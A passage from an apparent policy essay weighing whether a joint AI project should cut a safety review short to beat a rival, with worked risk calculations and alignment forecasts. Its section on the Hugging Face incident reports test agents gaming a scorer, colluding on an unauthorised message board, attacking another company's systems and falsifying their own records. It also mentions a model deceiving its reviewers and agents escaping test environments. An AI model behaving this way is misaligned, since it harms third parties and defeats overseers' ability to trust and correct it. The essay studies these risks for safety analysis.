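There are ways out of the dilemma. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over seemingly harmless activity by a nuclear-armed rival, though they think this might change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Katzke and Futerman accept that a rival may refrain from attacking if it thinks it can win the race. The imaginary rival is only three months away, so it probably thinks it can. But Katzke and Futerman also point out that nobody in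 a race that close has time to spare for safety.

If the project releases its model to the public, a competitor can copy its abilities without spies by sending it large numbers of questions and training its own system on the answers, a technique called distillation. Keeping the model for internal use would prevent this, but the weights would still be worth stealing. Either way, a project that hurried to get ahead of a reckless developer could give that developer a better system.

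Trying to stay ahead can also make the rival hurry. Amodei's September essay asked American companies to slow down, but it also asked Washington to deny China advanced chips. Stan (2026) reported the response in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who said that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate shared the aim of containing China. If Beijing can read a proposal to slow down as hostile, an emergency vote to suspend the project's checks and finish first would be unlikely to reassure it.

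Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive military advantage makes the risk of losing control of an AI system worse in two ways. A system that could defeat every army on earth would be a mortal danger to its own developers if it stopped obeying them. To get so far ahead of other AI, it would probably also have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop new methods of control. Anyone who thinks the rival's system could conquer the world should therefore be unusually worried about releasing a similar one.

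The last barrier concerns the winner's own country. Even a perfectly obedient system would give the few people who controlled it enormous power over their fellow citizens, and perhaps the means to stage a coup. In a joint project, the partners' vetoes are supposed to prevent this. Suspending those vetoes to protect the world from a rival dictatorship would remove some of the protection against one at home.

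Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are better off holding back together, provided each can check that the others are doing so. But they give an example in which a state should race if it cares only about its own survival. In it, the United States believes that developing superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of human extinction. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China develops superintelligence instead and then either loses control of it or dominates the United States. The example treats loss of control and domination as equally bad, so the 20 per cent risk is worse than the 10 per cent risk and the United States goes ahead.

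The result depends on that equality. Suppose China would always keep control, and domination is 0.4 times as bad as extinction. Holding back then has an expected harm of 0.08 and going ahead has one of 0.10, so the United States should wait. The example also assumes the third premise, that American success would stop China.

### Is the project's model safer than the rival's?

The partners know something alarming about their own model and very little about the rival's. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that even published measurements of models' capabilities are often wrong. Spies who can estimate when a system will be ready may have no idea whether it is aligned. Partners who already think the rival is reckless will tend to guess that its model carries a high risk, and if they guess high enough, almost any model of their own will look acceptable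 by comparison.

A shortened review that kept the right tests might justify some confidence in the project's model. In the imaginary case, however, a shortened set of tests could easily leave the model's deceptive behaviour unexplained. It is also not enough for the project's model to be slightly safer than the rival's if the rival deploys anyway, because the risks from the two models then add up.

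A ten-week review would cut the project's lead over the rival from three months to about three weeks. In that time, the project would have to repair its networks, strike a bargain or build a permanent lead. Each extra week of testing makes the project's model more likely to be the safer one, but it also makes finishing first less likely to stop the rival.

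## When skipping review lowers the total risk: a worked calculation

Under given assumptions, we can calculate whether the safety that a full review adds is worth the time it gives the rival. The calculation below uses invented inputs for the imaginary case, so the totals matter less than the input values at which the answer changes.

### The quantities

The calculation compares completing the full review (F) with suspending it (S). It measures losses on a scale from 0, where the project's AI works as intended, to 1, a catastrophe. It needs five inputs:

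- *r* is the chance that the project's model causes a catastrophe if the project deploys first.
- *w* is the chance that the rival deploys first, either because it is faster or because the project's model fails its review.
- *q* is the chance that the rival's model causes a catastrophe.
- *e* is enmity, the loss if the rival's AI works and stays under the rival's control.
- *b* is prevention, the chance that finishing first stops the rival from imposing its own risk.

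Only *r* and *w* depend on whether the partners do the full review, so each has two values, such as *r*F with the review and *r*S without it.

The idea of enmity comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model of an AI race, a team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is enmity. The model leaves out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Only the winner's precautions matter, which amounts to assuming that *b* is 1.

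If the rival is first, there is a catastrophe with probability *q*, and otherwise the loss is *e*. The expected loss is therefore:

*L* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*e*

If the project is first, its own model causes a catastrophe with probability *r*. If it doesn't, the world still faces the rival's risk unless the project has managed to prevent it:

*A* = *r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)*L*

Weighting these two results by the chance of each gives the overall expected loss:

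*E* = *wL* + (1 − *w*)*A*

*E* includes the harm from a rival that keeps control of its AI, so an *E* of 0.17 does not mean a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe.

### The condition for suspending the review

Suspension is better when *E*S is smaller than *E*F. The difference between them is:

*E*F − *E*S = (*w*F − *w*S)*L* + (1 − *w*F)*A*F − (1 − *w*S)*A*S

Replacing *A*S with *A*F + (*A*S − *A*F) and collecting terms shows that this difference is positive when:

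(*w*F − *w*S)(*L* − *A*F) > (1 − *w*S)(*A*S − *A*F)

The left side is what the partners gain by skipping the review. It multiplies the extra chance that the rival goes first if they do the review (*w*F − *w*S) by how much worse that would be than the project going first with a reviewed model (*L* − *A*F). The right side is what they lose by skipping it. It multiplies the chance that the project goes first without a review (1 − *w*S) by the extra loss from releasing an unreviewed model (*A*S − *A*F).

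The added risk from skipping review has the larger multiplier because the project would sometimes win without hurrying. Suppose it would finish first in 50 of 100 races with the full review and in 80 without it. Suspending the review changes the winner in only 30 races. In the other 50 that the project wins, it would have won anyway, so suspending the review only makes the released model more dangerous.

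If finishing first does nothing to stop the rival, *b* is 0 and the expected loss simplifies to:

*E* = *L* + (1 − *w*)*r*(1 − *L*)

The world now faces the rival's full risk whatever the project does, and the project can only add to it. Suspending review raises both *r* and the chance that the project is first, so it can never lower the total. This is the argument that a second dangerous model adds a second risk. If enmity is also 0, a project that is sure to go first adds *r*(1 − *q*), as in the earlier sum for two independent risks.

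*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) describes the opposite extreme, in which a catastrophe would hit every competitor equally. Tan argues that the catastrophe then has no effect on when each competitor decides to deploy, however terrible it would be. The same is true here if the two developers' models are equally dangerous, review doesn't change the risk, and the first to finish stops the other. The condition then reduces to (*w*F − *w*S)(1 − *q*)*e* > 0, so any enmity justifies suspension. The catastrophe affects the decision again when the two risks differ, and a useful review makes them differ by lowering *r*F below *r*S.

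### Four cases

The four cases below assume that the rival goes first half the time if the project completes its review and a fifth of the time if it doesn't (*w*F = 0.5, *w*S = 0.2). They also assume that enmity is 0.3 and that finishing first always stops the rival (*b* = 1), which is as favourable to suspension as possible. When *b* is 1, *A* equals *r*.

| Case | *r*F | *r*S | *q* | *E* with full review | *E* with suspension |
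|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy alignment | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.173 | **0.091** |
| Middling | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 | **0.350** | 0.370 |
| Hard alignment | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.95 | **0.783** | 0.873 |
| Hard, with a useless review | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.933 | **0.913** |

When alignment is easy, the review removes two percentage points of risk, which is too little to justify the delay. Whenever skipping the review lets the project win a race it would otherwise lose, the expected loss falls from *L* = 0.335 to 0.03.

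In the middle case, the review is much more valuable because it cuts the project's risk from 30 to 5 per cent. Out of 100 races, suspending the review wins 30 that the project would have lost, and reduces the loss by 0.35 in each, or 10.5 in total. But it adds 0.25 to the loss in each of the 50 races that the project would have won anyway, or 12.5 in total. Keeping the review therefore lowers the loss by 2 per 100 races, and small changes to the inputs would reverse that. Suspension would be better if *q* were above 0.60, if *r*S were below 0.275 or if enmity were above 0.43.

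The hard case gives the least intuitive result. Even an enmity of 1 would not justify suspending review, although the rival's model is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. An unreviewed model from the project is nearly as dangerous, so winning the race lowers the risk by only 0.115 each time. Suspension would be justified only if the rival's success were more than six times as bad as a catastrophe.

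If the review is useless, the partners lose nothing by skipping it, and the project's model is slightly less dangerous than the rival's. Suspending the review therefore gives the lower expected loss, but that loss is still 0.913. Partners who believed these numbers should try to stop both systems, an option the calculation doesn't include. They would also need good evidence that the review was useless, because in the other hard case skipping it was a serious mistake. Which case is closest to the truth depends on how hard alignment is and what four more months of work could achieve.

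### Fear of the rival's control

If enmity is 0 in the easy case, the partners no longer mind who controls a working AI and care only about catastrophes. *L* then falls from 0.335 to 0.05. The expected loss is now 0.030 with the full review and 0.034 with suspension, so the full review is better.

The chances of a catastrophe are the same in the original easy case. Suspending the review there made a catastrophe slightly more likely, and was the better choice only because it made the rival less likely to end up in control of a working AI. Some partners may want to suspend the review because the rival is careless, but that argument fails with these numbers.

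In the easy case, however, suspending review lowers the total risk once *e* passes about 0.014. That is very little enmity, so it is important to know what a realistic value would be.

The formula of Roussel and colleagues is one way to choose the enmity *e*. A state gets 1 for winning the race safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely and −*C* for a catastrophe, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Converting these values to the scale used here gives *e* = *W*/(1 + *C*). Suppose the winner takes everything (*W* = 1). Enmity is then 0.5 if a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good (*C* = 1), and 0.1 if it is nine times as bad (*C* = 9). So somebody who considers extinction vastly worse than foreign domination has to choose a small *e*, however much they dislike the rival.

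*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, assumes instead that losing the race is as bad as winning it is good. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, enmity is 0.2, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, enmity is 0.02. Even at 0.02, suspension narrowly wins the easy case, 0.038 to 0.040. The blogger uses the same ratios to argue that both sides could agree to pause, since neither would want to break the agreement if the chance of doom was above 10 per cent at the first ratio or 1 per cent at the second. The partners don't have that option if the rival is going ahead regardless.

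### If finishing first does not stop the rival

The four cases assume complete prevention. The next table lowers it, and gives the expected loss with the full review and then with suspension.

| Case | *b* = 1 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy alignment | 0.173 / **0.091** | 0.255 / **0.221** | **0.338** / 0.351 |
| Middling | **0.350** / 0.370 | **0.504** / 0.552 | **0.659** / 0.734 |
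| Hard alignment | **0.783** / 0.873 | **0.879** / 0.931 | **0.976** / 0.989 |
| Hard, with a useless review | 0.933 / **0.913** | 0.957 / **0.952** | **0.981** / 0.990 |

Lowering prevention never makes suspension the better choice where it wasn't already, and when prevention is 0, the full review is better in all four cases. In the hard case, lowering prevention narrows the review's advantage from 0.090 to 0.013, because the rival then almost certainly causes a catastrophe either way. In the easy case, suspension remains better as long as *b* is above about 0.13, because the project risks so little. With a useless review, suspension is better only if *b* is above about 0.33.

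The essay *'Winning' AI Arms Races* challenges supporters of racing to explain how reaching AGI first helps if the winner then stands by while rivals catch up. Anyone without an answer should choose a low *b*. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months, and lists four ways it might keep competitors from building misaligned superintelligence. It could give them an alignment method cheap enough that they would use it, outpace them, persuade governments to restrain them, or sabotage them. The first option depends on the kind of knowledge that an unfinished review has not yet produced. The plan's writers accept substantial risk because the danger from other developers is greater, but they still consider an AI takeover arguably the most likely outcome.

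Whether the first superintelligence can stop later ones also affects whether a mutual pause can last. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that it defeats or prevents all of them. A commenter on the post points out that if the loser's misaligned AI could still cause doom, the only stable outcome above some level of risk would be for both sides to pause.

### The chance that the rival is first

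In the imaginary case, the values of *w* may be the hardest to defend. The partners expect the rival to be ready a month before the review ends, so setting *w*F at 0.5 assumes the rival has a good chance of being late or deciding to wait. Partners who trusted the intelligence estimate might choose 0.8. With complete prevention, suspension would then have the lower total risk in all four cases, including the hard one (0.873 against 0.892) and the middling one (0.370 against 0.530).

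But a rival that close is also hard to stop after a three-month head start. If *w*F is 0.8 and *b* is only 0.2, the full review again has the lower total risk in the middling case, at 0.629 compared with 0.661. The two options break even when *b* is about one third. Partners who raise *w*F because the rival is near should therefore also lower *b* from 1.

A comfortable lead shifts the calculation towards finishing the review. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America's advantage in computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. With that lead, *w*F would be close to *w*S, and the review would be worth finishing even in the easy case if it raised the rival's chance of going first by less than about five percentage points, from 20 to 25 per cent.

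*w*F must also be consistent with what the review does. Reviewers can lower *r* by finding faults that engineers then repair, or by rejecting dangerous models, and every rejection lets the rival go first. Suppose that in the hard case they can only reject models, and never reject a safe one. To cut the risk among approved models from 85 to 60 per cent, they would have to reject about 62 per cent of all models. The rival would then be first at least 70 per cent of the time, instead of the 50 per cent in the table. The full review would still give the lower total risk, but only by 0.856 to 0.873, and it would give the higher risk if delays pushed *w*F above about 0.75. The table's larger margin for the hard case therefore assumes that the project can use the four months to repair its model.

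Replacing the single figures with ranges is one way to handle this much uncertainty. In *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, niplav (2024) used a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random, and was surprised that the result favoured racing. The same analysis favoured campaigning for an international project over racing if the campaign had at least a 20 per cent chance of success. Someone still has to choose the ranges, and *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* warns that "choosing parameters and credences somewhat carefully" can produce a sloppy argument for racing. It also complains that people who make that argument show too little regret.

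### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation counts only losses. A working model might cure diseases or make people richer, and four months of delay would postpone those benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list the benefits of AGI among the arguments for racing. Economists study the trade-off between growth and catastrophic risk in a separate literature, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites but does not build into its model. Including the benefits would strengthen the case for suspending review. In the middling case, they would have to be worth more than 0.02 of a catastrophe to change the answer. If a catastrophe means 100 million deaths, that equals two million lives saved, which is a lot to expect from an earlier release but perhaps not impossible.

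The calculation also assumes there are no later rounds. The project that wins will want to build a more powerful model, and another rival may then be close behind. If each release carried a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, three releases would have a 66 per cent chance of causing at least one, compared with 14 per cent if each carried a 5 per cent risk. A partner who agrees to suspend the review once should consider how often the same emergency is likely to recur.

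Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the losing state might carry on, although their model stops when one state succeeds. In the calculation here, the rival can continue when *b* is below 1, but it assumes that a project beaten to deployment adds no further risk. If that project always released its model afterwards, the review's advantage in the middling case would grow from 0.020 to 0.032, because its late model would at least have been reviewed.

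The calculation also holds the rival's speed and carefulness fixed, although the rival might react to the project's choice. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a 2026 blog post, criticises the usual argument against pausing for making the same assumption. It notes that Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model alarmed governments, and that the head of Germany's information security agency responded by calling for a national AI safety institute. If completing the review made the rival more careful, *q* would fall, and if it made the rival hurry, *w*F would rise. Finally, the calculation assumes the emergency is real, but the rival may be nowhere near deployment.

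## How hard alignment is, and how much time would help

In the worked calculation, the value of a review came down to how far it lowered the chance that the project's model would cause a catastrophe. That depends on how hard alignment is, and people who call alignment "hard" can mean quite different things. Four questions are worth keeping apart:

1. How likely is a model that nobody has reviewed to be dangerously misaligned?
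2. If it is, would a review detect the problem?
3. Could the developers then fix it with a few more weeks, months or years of work?
4. Does the rival face the same difficulty?

Someone can be optimistic about how often training produces sound models but pessimistic about whether review can catch the flawed ones, or the reverse. An engineer who thinks most models come out of training badly flawed, but that the flaws are easy to find and repair, should strongly support review. One who thinks models are usually fine, but that nobody could tell if one wasn't, should see little point in it.

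### How the answers bear on the exemption

If unreviewed models are almost always safe, the partners will usually give up four months of their lead for a review that finds nothing. The exemption becomes easier to defend as danger becomes more likely, but only if the reviewers can detect the danger. A review that misses the problem takes just as long and leaves the partners overconfident.

Reviewers can still reject a model that nobody can repair, but how much that helps depends on the rival. Rejecting it is clearly right if the rival has found a safer way to train, but if the rival's model has the same flaw, the world will get a flawed model anyway.

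The answers can be combined in a formula. Let *m* be the chance that the unreviewed model is dangerous, *d* the chance that reviewers detect the danger, and *f* the chance that engineers can then fix it in time. *L* is the expected loss if the rival goes first, as before. Suppose that a dangerous model would certainly cause a catastrophe, that reviewers never raise a false alarm, that finishing first stops the rival, and that the rival goes first whenever the project cannot fix its model. Before counting the cost of delay, the review then avoids an expected loss of:

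*V* = *md*[*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *L*)]

A repair avoids the whole catastrophe, which counts as a loss of 1. A refusal still leaves the loss from whatever the rival does, *L*, so it saves only 1 − *L*. The table uses the earlier figures for danger and for the rival, with enmity at 0.3, and an assumed detection rate of 70 per cent for dangerous models, however hard alignment is.

| Alignment | Danger (*m*) | Repair (*f*) | Loss if the rival is first (*L*) | Loss avoided by review (*V*) |
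|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.335 | 0.020 |
| Middling | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.650 | 0.169 |
| Hard | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.965 | 0.050 |

Review is most valuable when alignment is moderately hard. When alignment is easy, reviewers have few problems to find. When it is very hard, they find many, but engineers can seldom fix them and the rival's model is almost as bad. Reviewers would probably also detect a smaller share of the problems in the hard case, and if they detected 30 per cent, the value of review there would drop to 0.021.

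But this holds only if alignment is hard for everybody. If the rival in the hard case had found a reliable alignment method, so that its model had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the review would avoid a loss of 0.41, nearly all of it by refusing to release the project's own model.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence from 2026 on how frontier models behave comes from the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and nearly all their data came from one week in July.

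OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent breaks into a program and retrieves a hidden "flag" as proof. Greenblatt (2026) describes how one agent decided it could not solve its exercise legitimately and set up a message board on OpenAI's internal systems. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked on every exercise. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, used the board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026).

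The agents already had the flags, but they attacked because they mistakenly believed that an automatic scorer would fail them if it detected their cheating. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. The investigators also found that agents had deliberately falsified records of their own actions in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. All of these falsifications were crude tests that were easy to notice. The agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

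The July incident shows that a frontier model can behave very badly without any grand hidden aim. The agents attacked another company's systems while trying to pass a test. This matters for the imaginary case, in which the reviewers are wondering whether their model's deception is a harmless quirk or a sign of secret plans, because the agents' behavior in July was neither.

It is much less clear how often models would do this. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as not intended for release. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity, and most of the agents that OpenAI was testing never found the message board. The exercises also made this behaviour more likely. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation* notes METR's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the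 target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, and calls the exercises a significant cause. Another commenter quotes an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part.

The harm was small, but perhaps only because the agents could not do more. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, unreviewed models can become more dangerous from one year to the next even if their alignment gets no worse.

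The evidence on detection is mixed. The investigators could read the agents' reasoning and sort the motives they found there. But OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. The investigators had far too much material to read unaided, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models, at a cost the LessWrong commenters put at about $400,000. One of these models did not plainly describe an agent's conduct as malicious and deceptive, and another then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The investigators could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Greenblatt's chief conclusion is that good methods for understanding or overseeing swarms of AI agents do not yet exist.

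Even so, a short investigation changed the explanation of what happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's early account, in which the agents broke in to steal solutions. The investigation found that the agents already had a cheat and were trying to fool the scorer. Hiding the solutions better might have been enough if the early account had been complete, but it would have done little to stop this behavior.

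The incident reveals little more about how to fix the problem. Removing the impossible exercises might take days, but an agent that stops cheating on fair tasks may cheat again on unfair ones. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's planned remedies and the effectiveness of its existing safeguards.

Some evidence suggests that a rival would face the same difficulty. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic had reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat. When competing companies have the same trouble, the most likely cause is the methods they share. A rival outside those companies might train its models differently, but the partners would need a reason to think so.

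### Would another year or two be enough?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, disagree about how much time developers need for alignment, though both want to slow AI development.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the time. Models were too weak to deceive or manipulate people to any significant degree, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models provide plenty of evidence about what works and what goes wrong. In September 2026, he wrote that if slowing down bought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and developers spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk. In his November essay, he argued that the probability of disaster depends on how carefully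 developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks they can make the risk very small with the right choices.

The AI Futures Project responded a day after that essay appeared. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He does not believe developers could learn in a year or two how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even if AI speeds up the research. His colleague Thomas Larsen told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that development should be spread over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

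The two sides are partly talking about different targets. Cutting a risk from 40 to 20 per cent would be a great reduction, but the remaining risk would not be very small. So Amodei could be right about what a year or two would achieve even if Lifland is right about how long it takes to be safe. The November essay is harder to reconcile with Lifland's view. Lifland reads it as implying that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough, while acknowledging that Amodei does not explicitly say so. Amodei's plan includes coordination with China, though he insists that pausing is infeasible and undesirable.

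In its scenario *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends pausing research and development on AI capabilities as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume development only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as it could without losing. *AI 2040* says that the industry has convinced itself that it can work out how to control superintelligence as it goes along, and so has "no remotely adequate plan". The project doesn't expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone.

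Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out a bleaker view in *The Problem*, that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. They write that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". On this view, researchers need a far better understanding of AI, which a review of a finished model would be very unlikely to provide.

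A more hopeful approach doesn't require a full solution to alignment. A 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment research blog compares audits to bumpers. When an audit turns up signs of misalignment, the developers quickly guess the cause, rewind the later stages of training as far as necessary and try again. They repeat this until the model looks well aligned, or until it keeps failing in the same way and they have to change plans. Each round might take weeks rather than years. The weakness is that if audits miss certain kinds of flaws, repeated attempts could select a model with those flaws.

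### Estimates of risk by length of slowdown

Lifland has also estimated the value of time. For each of several plans that the United States might follow, including the AI Futures Project's own, he estimated the length of "takeoff" and the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. Takeoff is the time between the arrival of AI that can automate programming and the arrival of AI that could seize power. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reproduces his figures, and the table converts the chances of avoiding a takeover into risks of one.

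| Plan | Length of takeoff | Risk of misaligned takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Race at close to full speed | about 1 year | 75% |
| The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 60% |
| Domestic regulation buys more time | about 1.5 years | 55% |
| Sabotage of China's projects extends the lead | about 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| Verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 28% |

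These figures are one forecaster's judgements. Each is his median across different ways of carrying out the plan, assuming the country attempts it from early 2029. He says he is "very much not confident" in the precise values, though he is confident that the international slowdown is substantially better than the plans above it in the table. Other forecasters at the AI Futures Project may well disagree. Daniel Kokotajlo, its executive director, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even with the slowdown, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Total catastrophe is a different outcome from misaligned takeover, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

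The risk falls unevenly as the takeoff gets longer. Moving from an all-out race to a company that gives up some of its lead adds only about five weeks to the takeoff, yet it lowers the risk by 15 percentage points. Five extra weeks can hardly explain a drop that large, but a company willing to give up some of its lead presumably also does more with the time it has, such as investigating warning signs and holding back models that show them. After that, the risk falls much less for each month added. Domestic regulation adds nearly five months and removes five points. Going from there to the international slowdown adds four and a half years and removes 27 points, or six points a year.

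At those two slower rates, four months would lower the risk by about two to four points. This is a crude way to value a review, since the estimates describe whole national strategies and not a single model, but it gives a rough idea of when the exemption would be worthwhile. Suppose a review cut the risk from 75 to 60 per cent, as much as Lifland expects from the more responsible company. Suppose also that the rival's chances of going first are the same as before (50 per cent with a full review and 20 per cent without), and that finishing first is certain to stop the rival. The full review would then be the better choice for any *L* below 1. If the review cut the risk only to 71 per cent, suspending it would be better once *L* passed about 0.82. A rival with a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and an enmity of 0.3 would be just above that.

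So the partners should care more about what happens during the review than about how many months it lasts. Four months could be worth far more than two to four points if engineers use them to trace the deception to its source and retrain the model, but the review may be worth less than that if reviewers run routine tests while everybody else works on the next model.

Lifland's modelling of delays supports the same conclusion. He considered making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve future ones. If they waited before every such improvement from January 2027, it would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying out, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively if it lasted throughout the takeoff. Postponing a model's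 training by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks his model slightly underestimates this delay.

A review that delays a public release by four months could also achieve less than hoped if the project keeps using the model internally to build its successor. The next model would arrive almost on schedule, and the reviewers would have to start again with a more capable system.

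### What each view implies for a four-month review

On Amodei's view, one to two years could greatly reduce the risk, and four months is a sixth to a third of that. This makes a review worthwhile but not sufficient. If the July incident is typical, and developers can often find out why a model misbehaves, his optimism about fixing models supports the exemption better than general pessimism about AI does.

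Lifland thinks alignment will take many years, so a four-month review could not solve it. Someone who accepted this might oppose the exemption and conclude that the project may as well release now. The AI Futures Project would instead hold the model back to gain time for a deal. The review would then be useful mainly because it gives the partners a reason to wait while they negotiate, and its findings might help persuade the rival.

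But if the rival refuses, the same forecasters would slow down only as much as they could without losing. In the imaginary case, they would stop the review shortly before the end of the third month, much as Amodei's limit would require. The dispute over how many years alignment needs is serious, but neither side would insist on a fourth month of review in this situation.

Bensinger and colleagues might insist on the fourth month of review, but not because they expect it to make the model safe. If current methods lead to extinction whoever uses them, the reviewers should refuse to pass a superintelligent model however long the review lasts, and the partners should also work to stop the rival. The model in the imaginary case is more capable than any in use but may still be far from superintelligent, so even people who hold this view could disagree about whether to release it.

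The value of a lead also depends on when it is used. The responsible company in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* would keep going until its AI systems could take over AI research and safety work, then pause and use up most of its lead. The later the pause, the more useful work the AI systems can do during it. A rule that required four months of review for every model would use up the lead early, on weaker systems, and leave little for the stage when each month would help most.

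This is a good argument for making the length of a review depend on what the model can do, but not for suspending the review in the hypothetical case, where the model has already deceived its reviewers. The roadmap says that a company might need to pause earlier than planned if its control methods stopped working.

They also describe a way to finish the safety work once the lead is used up. The leading developer could stop increasing its models' capabilities, let a competitor overtake it, put all its resources into safety and offer the results to whoever is then in front. They call this "self immolation" and think company leaders are very unlikely to choose it, although it might turn out to have been the right choice. They also warn that a competitor may not use the methods it receives, but note that this is a convenient belief for anyone who wants to stay ahead. In the imaginary case, the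 partners who wanted to keep the review would be asking for a mild version of the same sacrifice, since the project would be behind for only a month.

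## What a shortened review can and cannot establish

Extra staff and computers speed up some parts of a review but barely speed up others, so whether a ten-week review would catch the worst faults in the project's model depends on which parts take the most time.

### Which parts can go faster

The table gives a rough sorting of the work.

| Part of the review | What would speed it up | Could it continue during limited use? |
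|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of dangerous capabilities | More computing | No, because the results decide which uses are acceptable |
| Experts trying to break the safeguards | More experts, if the project can find them | Yes, if the users are few and trusted |
| Alignment tests in simulated situations | More computing | Partly |
| Finding the cause of a known fault | More staff, up to a point | Only if the fault could do little harm in that use |
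| Repairing the fault and testing again | Very little | No |
| Closing security gaps | More staff, up to a point | No, because a thief needs only one gap |
| Watching the model do real work | Nothing | Yes, and it cannot happen any other way |

Automated tests are the easiest part to speed up. A batch of hacking exercises that would take one cluster of computers a month could be run on thirty clusters in a day. Repairs are much harder to speed up, because engineers have to work out what went wrong, retrain the model, and then repeat many of the tests, since the retrained model is slightly different.

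Suppose that *s* weeks of the review must be done in sequence and the other *p* weeks of work can be split among reviewers. With *k* times the staff and computing, the review takes *s* + *p*/*k* weeks. Four months is about 17 weeks. If only six of those weeks are sequential, tripling the resources cuts the review to 9.7 weeks, and the partners get their ten-week review without dropping any tests. If twelve are sequential, the same increase cuts it only to 13.7 weeks, by which time the rival may have deployed, and no amount of extra resources would bring it below twelve. In the imaginary case, the remaining work is mostly finding out why the model deceived its reviewers, and much of that is sequential.

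Testing safely can also take unplanned time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in August 2026 that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people. It paused its riskiest hacking tests while several teams tightened internet access controls, set up live monitoring and reconsidered the tests' design. It could resume most testing only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A similar pause would use up a large part of a ten-week review.

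### How long testing has taken

Ten weeks is generous by industry standards. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to examine its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. A ten-week review would have caught those capabilities but left little time to address them.

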